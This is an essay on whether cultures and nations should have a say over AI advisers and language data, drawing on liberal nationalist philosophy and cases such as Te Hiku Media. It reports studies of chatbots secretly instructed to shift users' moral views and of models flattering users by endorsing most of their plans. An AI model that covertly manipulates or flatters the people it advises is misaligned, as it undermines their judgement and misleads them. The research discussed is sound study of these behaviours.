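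A Korean recruitment site asked 1,110 young job seekers in August 2026 where they turn first with a worry, according to *"사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026). Friends came first at 31%, followed by AI at 26% and family at 18%. Of those who had confided in an AI, 76% said they had acted on its advice. The respondents are not typical of Koreans in general, but the result suggests that some people now ask a chatbot questions they might once have asked a parent.

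Most of the moral advice that AI gives is likely to come in answers to practical questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a sample of conversations from March and April and found that in about 6% of them, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Three quarters of these conversations were about health, careers, relationships or money. Ethics was a separate, smaller category, but a question about whether to leave an ageing mother for a job abroad would probably be counted under careers.

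### Does the advice change what people think?

A chatbot can change people's moral views if someone designs it to. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. The participants then discussed four cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to shift their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

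When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.49 to 7.10 and was 6.97 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though only 26 people had given ratings low enough for this part of the test. Ratings in the control cases hardly changed. The participants found both chatbots equally convincing, so they seem not to have noticed the pressure.

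The sample is small, and the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people repeat a questionnaire. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Even with these limits, the experiment shows that a chatbot can shift people's answers when instructed to, which is a reason to worry about whoever instructs it, whether a company or a government.

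An ordinary chatbot had no such effect in a larger experiment. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The experiment involved 572 people, including the human advisers. The average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. People still rated the AI as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

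When Maier and colleagues put the donation question to GPT-5.5 directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It also endorsed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. The model mostly went along with users despite its consistent answer when tested alone, so in this experiment, at least, flattery was a bigger problem than imposing foreign values.

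A donation from a lottery that the participant will probably not win matters much less than a marriage or a quarrel with a father. The reasons given with the advice also seem to matter. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that an AI's bare answers to moral questions had little influence, while answers with reasons produced as much conformity as pressure from other people. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment in which people seldom adopted poorly justified moral advice.

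If AI persuades people mainly by giving reasons, it does not threaten autonomy as Raz understands it, since a person can be convinced by a good argument and still be the author of her life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes harder cases. In one group of conversations, which ranged from about ten exchanges to more than 200, users repeatedly asked whether their spending, dating or career choices were "okay". The AI told them what they should do, and they often adopted its standards without any moral reasoning of their own. A national model would not solve this problem, because a chatbot with entirely local values could do the same damage.

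### Do models have different values in different languages?

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They translated the scenarios into seven more languages, making 1,152 in all, and gave them to eleven models. An AI judge scored each written answer from 1 (strongly rejecting the limit) to 5 (strongly endorsing it).

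Most models accepted limits on rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. The largest gap was in GPT-3.5, an old model, which averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil ones, and they accepted limits more readily during natural disasters than during civil unrest. Samway and colleagues queried the models between June and October 2025, so current models may well score differently.

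The study gives little evidence that a model's answers in Chinese represent opinion in China, or its answers in Hindi opinion in India, because it did not compare the answers with opinion polls in either country. Different models also gave widely different answers in the same language. In Zulu, the averages ranged from 1.74 for Claude to 4.30 for a Qwen model, and they can't both match what Zulu speakers think, though the researchers advise caution about their Zulu translations.

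Instructions affected the models' answers more than language did. Samway and colleagues told the models to defend either individual rights or government authority, and measured how far the average score moved between the two. In English it moved by 3.10 points on average, out of a possible 4, while the largest gap between languages was 1.78. Asking for a number instead of a written answer also changed the results. Samway and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Khan and colleagues that trivial changes of format could shift a model's answers by more than the real differences between cultures.

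*Clash of Languages* (2026) looked at which position models treat as politically neutral on 14 topics in different languages. Two languages could differ widely on one topic but differ less, or in the opposite direction, on another, so no language had a fixed lean. Some languages clustered together, but the clusters did not follow the usual divisions between civilisations, such as Western and Islamic.

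An apparent cultural difference between models can also have a cause other than culture. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave three models a questionnaire about personal values. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 put less weight on power and achievement than its American rivals, as a theory of Chinese collectivism would predict. But its explanations, such as "As an AI, I don't have personal goals," show that its lower scores partly reflect how chatbots describe themselves.

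Most of these differences are therefore poor evidence of local opinion. Some are noise from wording and format, and others may be systematic without reflecting anyone's opinion. Samway and colleagues suggest, for example, that Claude's safety training in English may not carry over fully to other languages. If that is the explanation, a Hindi speaker who gets answers friendlier to state power is getting a less careful product, and the remedy is the same as for a bad translation.

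A language is a poor guide to a country's opinions. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) sensibly compares models with surveys of countries, so it tests English answers separately against surveys from Britain, Kenya and the United States. But the donation experiment suggests that we would learn little from any of these tests about what a model says to a particular user after ten minutes of conversation.

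### A marriage the family wants

Sana, an invented user, is a 26-year-old teacher in Lahore. Her parents have found her a husband, the son of family friends. She has met him twice and has nothing against him, but she does not want to marry him. Her mother says that refusing would humiliate both families and make it harder for her younger sister to marry. Sana asks a chatbot, in Urdu, whether she should refuse.

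| Design of the adviser | What Sana might read |
|---|---|
| One foreign default for everybody | It is your life. Tell your parents no and hold firm. |
| Deference to the local majority | Most people here would trust their parents' judgement about a decent man, and so should you. |
| Local knowledge, with the judgement left to her | What a refusal tends to cost, which relative might raise it with her father, how to ask for more time, and questions about what she wants |
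| Advice from a community she has chosen | An answer in the terms of the religious school, women's group or other body whose guidance she has selected |

**One foreign default.** This answer doesn't restrict Sana. It may be the only argument she hears for that side, and Kymlicka thinks people need to meet alternatives to what they grew up with. But it describes her options badly. She could turn down this man and let her parents look for another, without rejecting their role altogether. Refusing a match also means something different in Lahore than in Los Angeles, and an adviser that misses this won't help her decide.

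Whether the advice harms users' self-respect depends on its tone. Margalit and Raz's view allows outsiders to disagree with a people's customs, but an adviser that treats every arranged match as abuse tells millions of users that their families are sick. The ban on internal restrictions does not apply here, because none of Sana's groups has imposed anything on her.

**Deference to the majority.** Sana's mother has already told her what the majority thinks. If a government required AI to defer to that view, the requirement would come very close to an internal restriction. Nobody would punish Sana for refusing, but the state would be making her private adviser repeat her relatives' case and leave out the other side. A company that chose the same default would do her much the same harm.

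The policy might please people who share the majority's view, and some would feel respected. Sana would hear that her doubts are un-Pakistani. A Hindu or Christian in Lahore would get a model's guess at the Muslim majority's view of marriage. Eriksson and colleagues found that such guesses make societies look much more alike than they are.

The policy looks even worse in other cases. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. It also notes that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex relations. In a country where most people regard homosexuality as an illness, a system that deferred to them would tell a gay teenager the same.

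**Local knowledge with the judgement left to the user** does best on autonomy. The AI tells Sana what her options are like, including the unattractive parts, and lets her weigh them. It also respects her family's practice by taking the trouble to understand it, and it gives nobody in the group power over her.

Some evidence suggests that people want advisers who understand them but don't simply agree with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain three AI advisers for eight everyday dilemmas. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. For example, it might tell someone who cares most about family, and so is inclined to turn down a promotion, that the extra money is a way of caring for the children.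 The share who wanted none of the advisers rose from 12% to 38% when participants were asked about letting one act on their behalf rather than consulting it. Sana might similarly welcome an argument about what she owes her parents but want to make the decision herself.

One objection is that leaving the judgement to the user is itself a Western habit. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu et al., 2024) found that Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI, and more important to connect with it, than European Americans did. But people can want a warmer assistant without wanting someone else to decide whom they marry. And if the judgement is left to Sana, she can still choose to do as her parents ask. Liberal nationalists think a culture deserves protection because people can examine it, so they are not neutral here and don't claim to be.

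A better objection is that nobody can describe a practice without leaning one way. An adviser that opens with the sister's prospects will steer Sana towards accepting, and the conformity experiment suggests that reasons are exactly what people respond to. Asking Sana what matters to her before listing any downsides would reduce the problem but not remove it. The design also needs an exception. If her relatives have threatened her, the adviser should tell her plainly that nobody may force her to marry, and help her find somewhere safe.

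Tamir would like an AI that gives advice from the perspective of a community the user has chosen, because it lets people belong to a culture by choice. A devout woman may want to know what her own tradition teaches rather than read a neutral survey. Such an AI also supports her self-respect by treating her community as a source of wisdom rather than as background information.

The most important question is whether the choice is really Sana's. If her brother sets up her phone, or her school locks the setting, the community's advice becomes an internal restriction. Even if she chooses freely, she may be picking the answer in advance, because she can guess what a feminist group or a conservative seminary will say about the match. A sensible version would let her change the setting privately and would mention that other members of the same community see the matter differently.

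The third design is therefore the best default, and the fourth is a good option to offer in addition. Under this arrangement, the people of Lahore are entitled to have their practices described correctly, but not to decide what Sana should do.

### Principles that everyone could accept

Many philosophers would start instead with principles for AI that all peoples can share. In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made an influential case for this. Gabriel argued that we should ask whether there is a fair way to choose principles while people go on disagreeing, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found that theory could not expect to persuade everybody, so building it in would mean imposing it, and with a powerful technology that could amount to domination.

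One of Gabriel's answers uses John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are the obvious candidate for such principles. Some people believe in them because they think life is sacred, others because rights limit what states can do. Writers have found support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

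Gabriel considered letting each society align AI with its own principles of justice and found the idea appealing, but saw three problems with it: some societies endorse oppressive practices, even decent local moralities can clash with one another, and a global technology may be hard to divide into national versions. The third problem looks less serious in 2026, now that a ministry can adapt an open model for a few million euros. The other two are as serious as ever, and liberal nationalists have to accept that the first is a problem, since their own theory limits what a group may do to its members.

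Gabriel also acknowledged the difficulties. Rights against interference have wide support but give little guidance, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights law deals mainly with what states owe individuals. Companies and rich countries had written most codes of AI ethics, and words like "fairness" in them hid disagreements. It might be too early to speak of a consensus.

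Under the human-rights approach, no adviser should tell Sana that she has no choice, because Article 16 of the Universal Declaration requires the free and full consent of both spouses to a marriage. But this principle leaves most of her questions open, including whether to refuse.

Kazeev and Phan want a minimum standard that does not rest on consensus. They say a model that faithfully reproduced every group's prejudices would give "bias a menu", and they argue that people's actual preferences often help keep bad institutions going. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, roughly nine in ten people told the World Values Survey that getting a job through personal connections was common. Using connections makes sense for each person, but an AI that helped everyone do it would entrench the system that made it necessary.

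Their floor has four parts: competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. An AI should aim to give help that works, but only within the limits set by the other three. Above the floor, they allow two kinds of variation. The AI should adapt its language, manners and assumptions to the user, and it should adapt its recommendations where reasonable people weigh real goods differently, such as independence and family loyalty. It should not adapt to values that fall below the floor, however popular they are.

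Kazeev and Phan answer the charge that the floor is Western by arguing that each part of it can be checked against something other than opinion. Statements can be checked against the facts, and advice can be checked against its results. This argument is convincing for accuracy but less so for competence, because someone has to decide which results count. Kazeev and Phan concede this and leave contested goals to the user.

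The floor is most useful against flattery. Anthropic found Claude sycophantic in 9% of conversations asking for guidance but in 25% of those about relationships, often because it took the user's account of a quarrel at face value. Anthropic has since trained newer models to do this less. An adviser that heard only Sana's side and told her that her mother was manipulative would fail Kazeev and Phan's test, even if Sana loved the answer.

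But the floor seems too low for what Kazeev and Phan want it to do. They say that commitments like theirs keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation. Yet an assistant that helps an Indian family find a groom of the right caste could be accurate, honest, lawful and very good at its job. Objecting to it requires a principle that people are equals, which none of the four parts supplies. Kazeev and Phan appear to rely on something like Gabriel's human rights without listing them.

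### Why shared principles need local interpretation

Liberal nationalists can accept the human rights and the demand for honesty. They add that people still have to interpret shared principles. Article 16 requires free consent to marriage, but it doesn't define how much family pressure makes consent unfree. A daughter can still consent freely if her father says he will be disappointed, but not if he threatens to beat her. It is less clear whether she can if he stops speaking to her for a year or will no longer pay for her master's degree.

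People in different countries may reasonably judge these cases differently, partly because families serve different purposes. Parents who expect to grow old in a child's house have a larger stake in whom the child marries than parents with a pension and a place in a care home. Miller would say that a public culture includes shared understandings of what relatives owe each other, and that people who live by them are usually better judges of a particular case than a policy team in San Francisco.

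Kazeev and Phan agree with much of this. They call advice that ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age "incompetent, not principled". A cosmopolitan could also agree and conclude that the company should hire good Pakistani advisers. On that view, local knowledge matters, but the Pakistani people need no authority over the system.

The liberal nationalist can answer that a society argues about what pressure is acceptable and sometimes changes its mind, so experts can't look up the answer, and outsiders who fix it for the society's chatbots are taking a side in that argument. This is a fair objection to a company that does so carelessly, but it applies equally to a ministry or a council of elders that wants to fix the answer, because Sana and the women who refused before her are also part of the society.

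A local interpretation can also defeat the principle. An official body might decide that a bride's silence counts as consent and call this the local understanding of Article 16. An interpretation should therefore at least leave the user able to say no and to hear from people in her own society who read the principle differently.

Within those limits, there is a good case for consultation and for adapting a system's information about families, marriage customs and the law to local conditions. A Pakistani panel would help Sana by correcting a chatbot's account of how people turn down a match, but it would restrict her if it could stop her from learning from the chatbot that many women do turn one down.

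## Who may speak for a people, and how far its say reaches

A people can have a real stake in how AI systems behave even if nobody has the standing to act for it. A panel of Pakistani advisers could correct a chatbot's account of how families arrange marriages, for example, but somebody has to pick the panel. If a ministry picks it, Sana may hear her mother's view again, now with official backing.

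In *Self-determination as a basic human right*, Holder separates the question of who may speak for a people from the question of whether that people has a right to govern itself. In the last years of apartheid, international organisations denied South Africa's government membership because it shut most of the population out of politics and so could not plausibly speak for them. The organisations did not conclude that South Africans had no right to govern themselves. Holder applies the same standard to minorities, so a body speaks for a minority group only if the group's structures let every member take part.

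Few governments, and hardly any cultural organisations, fully meet that standard. It seems sensible to apply it more strictly the more power a body wants over the group's members. An unelected language academy can advise a developer on spelling, but it would need much better credentials to decide what a chatbot may tell people about their rulers.

### A government that claims to speak for the culture

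The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services for the public in mainland China to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The rules ban some content that many countries restrict, such as advocacy of terrorism and ethnic hatred. They also ban content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Officials can take technical measures, such as blocking, against foreign services that break the rules.

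A liberal need not object to the twelve official values themselves, which include freedom, equality and the rule of law. But the Communist Party decides what they mean, and Chinese citizens cannot vote it out or campaign against its interpretation. Users can complain that a service breaks the rules, but the rules give them no way to challenge the values. Many Chinese people may well agree with the Party's account of their culture, but nobody can tell how many because the government suppresses the debate that would show it.

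Kai-Fu Lee, a leading Chinese AI entrepreneur, told Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, that different cultural zones will censor different things. Gardels gives the examples of criticism of the Party in China, blasphemy in the Islamic world, and speech about race and gender in the West. Western companies train chatbots to avoid giving offence, but an American who finds one chatbot too cautious can try another and criticise the first company in public. China's rules bind every AI service offered to the public and restrict such criticism too. A state ban on blasphemy would fail for a similar reason, since it would keep Muslims with doubts from reading the case for doubt.

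The Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia* notes that authoritarian governments argue their societies should not have to accept the Western values in AI systems. They may be right that default values set in California serve Chinese users badly. That would not entitle the Chinese Communist Party to replace those values with its own, and the Party's lack of a popular mandate does not give OpenAI one.

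Liberal nationalists can still support some of what the Chinese state does with AI. E-International Relations describes a project to digitise oracle bones and ancient inscriptions, and language models that process classical Chinese texts. These make more of their own past available to readers, who remain free to draw their own conclusions from it. Readers don't have the same freedom when they ask a public chatbot about the present.

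### Minorities and dissenters

A Tibetan who wants to read the case for independence can also object that the ban on inciting separatism protects the majority's idea of the nation. Democracies can put a majority's idea of the nation into AI too. E-International Relations calls India's approach comparatively pluralist, but adds that the government wants AI to fit a Hindu civilisational identity. About one Indian in seven is Muslim, and a national model could write excellent Urdu but still describe Muslims as outsiders in India.

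On the usual idea of self-determination, a people governs itself when outsiders leave it alone. Young (2005), in *Self-determination as non-domination*, argues that this idea offers minorities little help. Nearly every self-governing territory contains minorities, and a rule that outsiders must stay out allows the majority to dominate them. Young would suspend the rule when some members of a group dominate others.

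Kymlicka's point about double standards also applies to a nation that builds its own model. If the nation wants a say over a foreign model because the model's makers overlook it, it cannot consistently overlook its own minorities. A minority needs to control its own recordings and check how the model describes it, and one seat on a committee that always outvotes it would not be enough.

Dissenters are harder to protect, because they often have no organisation. In a 1997 essay, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that multiculturalism is often bad for women. Many cultures put much of their effort into controlling women's marriages, sexuality and work at home, and the people who negotiate for a group are usually its older men. Kymlicka would deny group rights to a culture that openly refuses women civil liberties. Okin replied that most of the control happens inside families,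 without being written into official rules. She thought some women might be better off if their culture died out or, preferably, changed. She also wanted women, especially young women, to take part in any negotiation over group rights.

Several liberal nationalists replied to Okin. Kymlicka agreed that control within the family is an internal restriction, and saw feminists as allies because they also object when institutions treat a dominant group's way of life as neutral. Raz pointed out that majority cultures oppress women too, so sexism cannot be a reason to protect only the majority's culture. Tamir largely agreed with Okin, and warned that giving a group power tends to strengthen its conservatives.

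Kymlicka's reply is right in principle but hard to apply, since outsiders can rarely see what happens within families. The practical answer is simpler for AI than for schools or family courts. A private assistant may be the only adviser a woman can consult without her relatives overhearing. If the group controlled it, her relatives would gain more power over her at home, where Okin thought they already had too much.

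Holder gives a reason against taking powers away from every group. When outsiders threaten a whole community, its members depend on one another more, and a woman may accept control at home in exchange for protection. Holder says that theorists end up betting on either the state or the group to look after individuals. Private advice makes that bet unnecessary, because neither the state nor the group has to have control.

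Some shared things need a common decision that binds even members who disagree. Holder imagines a community that owns its land together and forbids one member to plant potatoes in her back yard. She badly wants to, but growing potatoes matters less to her life than the power to decide about common land matters to everyone. By the same reasoning, a community could stop a member from selling its archive of songs to an advertising firm, but not from asking a chatbot about divorce, which matters a great deal to her and uses up nothing the others own.

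### Te Hiku Media and the recordings

Te Hiku Media exercises the kind of control that a shared archive needs. It belongs to five iwi, or tribes, in the far north of New Zealand, and its contest between canoe-racing teams produced 300 hours of spoken Māori. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), it describes itself as the guardian of its recordings rather than their owner. It manages them by Māori custom under a licence that sends any benefit back to the people the data came from. Outsiders can ask for access, but Te Hiku does not release the data openly. Its move into digital work began with a meeting in May 2013, where elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions.

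OpenAI, by contrast, got its Māori recordings from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that the company trained Whisper, a speech recogniser, on 680,000 hours of web audio, of which 1,381 hours (about 0.2%) were in Māori. Members of Te Hiku's research project criticised the release in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). According to a post by the programmer Simon Willison, they asked who had given OpenAI access to Indigenous data, and who had given it the right to build on that data and release the result openly.

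Te Hiku's control over a shared archive has not stopped foreign companies from using the language. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and Claude now write fluent standard Māori, and says that companies scraped the material without permission. Te Hiku leaves Māori users free to ask those systems anything they like, so its power over the archive does not extend to what anyone reads.

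Te Hiku does not need to speak for Māori as a whole, and whether it does is a separate question. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from less than eight hours of recordings of one woman, Ngaringi Katipa. He told 1News that her family, her clan and her tribes all have a say over the voice, whatever intellectual property law implies. He is discussing its guardianship with the three iwi she belongs to. He also hopes for separate language models for separate iwi, such as Maniapoto and Tūhoe, instead of one for all Māori. This fits Young's observation that "Maori" became a political category when local peoples organised together to face the settler state, and that the groups claiming self-determination are mostly smaller.

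Māori disagree among themselves about these matters. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori writer on technology, calls Māori themselves "perhaps the biggest culprit" in commercialising the language, and complains about people who coin new terms and do not share them, and about an online dictionary that charges its users. Another question is whose speech counts as correct. Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs Te Hiku, told NIRS that he wants to remove the influence of English on pronunciation. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) reports that Te Hiku's reviewers had checked 148 hours of volunteers' recordings and rated 17% as poor, for reasons such as incorrect pronunciation. An archive has good reason to keep a record of native speakers. But a grandchild who learned Māori at school in Auckland may sound like the recordings rated poor, and if a tool cannot understand her, she will go back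 to using English.

### Is it membership or redress?

The claim that Māori may control this data could rest on the value of their culture to them or on the harm colonisation did to them. Te Hiku's licence gives the second reason. It states that colonisation held back Māori people's ability to develop and innovate, and that open release would allow a digital form of colonisation. Mahelona traces the work to claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. After one claim, a tribunal agreed in 1986 that the Māori language was a *taonga*, or treasure. Proceeds from another claim, over the radio spectrum that mobile networks use, paid for Te Hiku's speech research.

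Consent and ordinary ownership explain a good deal of Te Hiku's control over its recordings, without any appeal to culture or colonisation. If a Danish local radio station had 3,500 hours of taped interviews with elderly farmers, it could refuse to give the tapes to OpenAI. Nobody ever colonised the farmers, but they spoke to the station on certain terms, and a stranger may not ignore those terms just because the tapes would be useful.

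Membership explains why a group, and not just each speaker, should decide. The recordings hold stories and ways of talking that many families share, and most of the elders who gave them cannot be asked again. Redress explains who should pay. The New Zealand state spent a long time discouraging the use of Māori and now funds Te Hiku's research, while the Danish station has no similar claim on the Danish government. Young reports that some non-Indigenous citizens think it inconsistent to want both self-government and a subsidy. But if a state took the means by which a people would have supported itself, a subsidy only returns some of what the state took.

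Holder thinks the right to self-determination is too weak if it rests on redress. Kymlicka and Allen Buchanan defend Indigenous rights largely as a response to injustice or unequal circumstances, which lets a state dispute the facts case by case. Holder would instead treat self-determination as a basic right of every people, because people who share much of their lives need to make decisions together about what they share. This is a good reason for some common control, but a developer cannot infer from it how much. For example, Danes share much of their lives, but it would be odd if that let them decide how the whole world uses Danish.

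Margalit and Raz add that a people unjustly expelled from a territory keeps its claim to it, but can lose that claim once the present inhabitants, who did nothing wrong, have built their lives there. Companies that scraped Māori speech cannot use this argument, because they took the speech within the last few years and are still using it themselves.

### Margalit and Raz's conditions, applied to AI

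Margalit and Raz's requirement of a substantial majority in the territory makes sense for a state, because a state governs everyone who lives there. But an AI system can behave differently for each account, language or institution, so a group can have its own version without governing its neighbours. The Roma, who don't meet the territorial condition, could set the terms for a Romani archive and help developers adapt a Romani assistant. Territory would also be the wrong test for Te Hiku, because 84% of its iwi members live outside the Far North.

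A government can block a website only for people inside its borders, and the block affects all of them, including tourists, minorities and dissenters. So the more a people relies on state power to exercise its say over AI, the more it needs the consent of everyone in the territory.

Margalit and Raz also required an overwhelming and lasting majority, because secession is so hard to undo. A three-year contract for a school chatbot is much easier to undo, so an ordinary majority should be enough, with a date for review. Some other decisions about AI are close to permanent. Once a community has released its recordings and thousands of people have copied them, it can't take them back, but if it withholds them, it can still release them later. Te Hiku's caution makes sense for this reason, and would even for a people with no colonial history.

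A people's claim to a say over AI also depends on its motives. Wanting to keep its uranium did not entitle Katanga to a state, and a government should not call a tariff that protects its software industry a defence of culture. Susan Aaronson distinguishes policies that develop AI at home from "AI nationalism", meaning policies that hamper foreign AI, intentionally or not. This distinction helps because effects are easier to see than motives are to prove. For example, if a rule on language quality exempts a local product that works badly in that language, the rule probably has another purpose.

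Respect for basic rights is easier to check for AI than for a new state, which nobody can test in advance to see whether it will persecute people. A developer or a court can ask a system 500 questions about divorce, religion and the government before and after a change, and compare the answers. But the condition also has to be stricter for AI, because it covers private conversations as well as public institutions.

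The last condition protects outsiders. They usually risk less from a Danish setting than from a new border, as long as the setting applies only to Danish users. Margalit and Raz add that a group that has exploited another can lose its unjust gains without compensation. By the same reasoning, nobody owes compensation to a company that has to remove recordings it took in violation of a community's terms.

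### A nation of 400,000 speakers

Velna is an invented country where 400,000 people speak Velnish. Of these, 30,000 are Tarri, a minority who speak Tarric at home. About 240,000 people use an assistant from a company in California. On a test about benefits, health and local law, the assistant gets 90% of the questions right in English, 72% in Velnish and 50% in Tarric. The government wants to set terms, and each rung of the ladder gives a different result.

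| Form of say | Is it necessary? | Individual rights | Cost to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Yes, as a start | Nobody loses anything | Some staff time |
| Local adaptation | Yes, since the gap is large | Safe if users can switch it off | Small if it applies only to Velna's users |
| National model | Only as a backup, or if the company refuses to cooperate | Safe if nobody has to use it | Almost none |
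| Conditions in public services | Yes | Protects people who depend on the service | The company may lose a contract |
| Conditions on all private products | No, once an adapted version exists | Up to 240,000 people may lose a tool | The company may leave the market |
| Veto | No | 240,000 people certainly lose it | The company loses all its sales there |

Suppose adapting the assistant costs €3 million and raises its scores to 86% in Velnish and 80% in Tarric. A separate national model would cost €20 million, or €50 per speaker, and score 84% in Velnish. The adapted assistant is cheaper and better. A hospital may still want its own small model in case the company pulls out, but that is an argument about reliable supply.

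Dividing the €3 million equally per head would give the Tarri €225,000, but a usable Tarric version costs €600,000. Funding it would mean spending €20 on each Tarri and about €6.50 on each other person. Raz's point about overheads justifies the difference, as does Young's view that weaker groups need enough support to take part on reasonable terms. A government that thought €600,000 too much for 30,000 people would struggle to explain why the Californian company should care about 400,000.

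Even a fair council can fail to represent a minority. If a council of 40 has seats in proportion to population, the Tarri get three and can lose every vote by 37 to 3. They should therefore control the Tarric recordings and settings. But they should not be able to block the Velnish version, because then 30,000 people could hold up something that 370,000 need. A Tarri woman who dislikes what her community's panel has written should also be able to use the Velnish version or the company's ordinary one.

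For public services, Velna could require 80% in both languages before any office uses the assistant. The original version fails and the adapted one passes. Applying the same rule to every private product is riskier. If the company earns €4 million a year in Velna and would spend €5 million a year on tests and compliance, it will probably leave. People who were getting 72% in Velnish, or 90% in English, would then lose the assistant. A richer market might earn the company enough to stay, but a small nation cannot count on that.

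Velna might also ask the company to give all users Velna's account of a 1921 border war. The neighbouring country has readers too, and it also lost people in the war. Velna can ask for the facts to be accurate and for its view to appear alongside its neighbour's, but it has no claim to decide what people abroad read.

### What the developer owes

On Margalit and Raz's account, a right to self-determination first of all gives others a duty not to impede it, and that duty falls mainly on the state that governs the territory. A foreign private company owes less because it has no general responsibility for Velna's culture, but it still has the duty not to impede. It should not write contracts that stop a ministry from changing supplier, or take recordings that a community has asked it to leave alone. This duty places little burden on a company and is the easiest to justify.

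A company has a duty to consult a people when it sells a service as suitable for them or wants to use their archive. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to comment but gives them no influence. They want individuals and communities to help govern any AI that shapes their lives, and they compare AI to a city that its residents should help to plan. They base this claim on people being affected by AI, so it would cover a foreign nurse in Velna as well as a Velnish poet. A modest test of good faith is whether the company publishes what the panel asked for, what the company changed and why it rejected the rest.

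Asking a company to let others adapt its system is a stronger demand, but a reasonable one where the system works badly and others are willing to do the work. The company could let a ministry add instructions and reference texts, and could offer further training where that is safe, but it need not hand over the model. It may refuse changes that would make the assistant lie to users or report them to the police for their opinions.

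Companies have no general duty to pay for a people's culture. Google gave Keegan's group a grant without attaching conditions or taking a share in the ownership, which let the group pay Katipa fairly. That was generous, and a good model for other gifts. But a people whose language depends on gifts has to hope that the giver stays interested, so taxes are a better source. A company does have a duty to pay when it uses something the community made. A contract can also cover more than payment. The terms for a project with Te Hiku, given in a media release on RNZ, forbid reuse of the treasured material beyond what the agreement allows and provide for a review of how well the tools handle dialect and old names.

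### The case against a veto

Cosmopolitans have a strong objection to any group veto. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. If Velna's parliament bans the assistant, a diabetic who used it to understand her test results loses something she needs, and other people's votes cannot make up for that. The ban might also do nothing for the Velnish language. Aaronson worries that such policies could divide the world into AI haves and have-nots. Small, poor countries would probably be among the have-nots.

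Liberal nationalists should accept this point about a ban on private use. They value a culture for the options it gives people, so they can hardly justify taking a source of options away from adults who want it. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* reaches a compatible conclusion from human rights law, in which cultural rights belong to both individuals and communities but must coexist with equality and non-discrimination.

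Liberal nationalists can still defend two narrower powers to refuse. A ministry that declines to put a poor system in its schools leaves every pupil free to use it at home. And a community that withholds its recordings takes away nothing that outsiders already had. But withholding them can disadvantage the community's own members. A Māori family in Sydney that relies on a foreign assistant may get worse Māori from it than they would if Te Hiku shared its data. This is a good reason for a guardian to approve uses that help its own members, wherever they live, but the decision is still the guardian's.

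The cosmopolitan also has to consider the power companies already have. A developer can drop Velnish from its next model without asking anyone who uses it. If it is wrong for 400,000 people to cut off one diabetic, it is hard to see why a product manager should be free to cut off all 400,000.

### Governing it together

Young's theory deals with this kind of power. She points out that the United States rarely interferes directly in Mexico's internal decisions but can still dominate Mexico, because American decisions set the conditions under which Mexicans have to act. Since leaving Mexico alone would not solve this problem, Young thinks that peoples who affect one another need joint bodies to settle disputes as equals, and that outsiders should otherwise stay out of each people's own affairs. Her model is Indigenous peoples, who mostly live among others and seldom want a separate state.

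A foreign AI company stands in a similar relation to Velna. It gives no orders, but it can change its prices, defaults or list of languages whenever it likes. Young's approach suggests that Velna should put less effort into becoming independent of the company and more into securing a regular forum for bargaining with it. Velna alone brings the company €4 million a year in sales. Together with 20 nations of the same size, it would bring €84 million, and the company would find them much harder to ignore.

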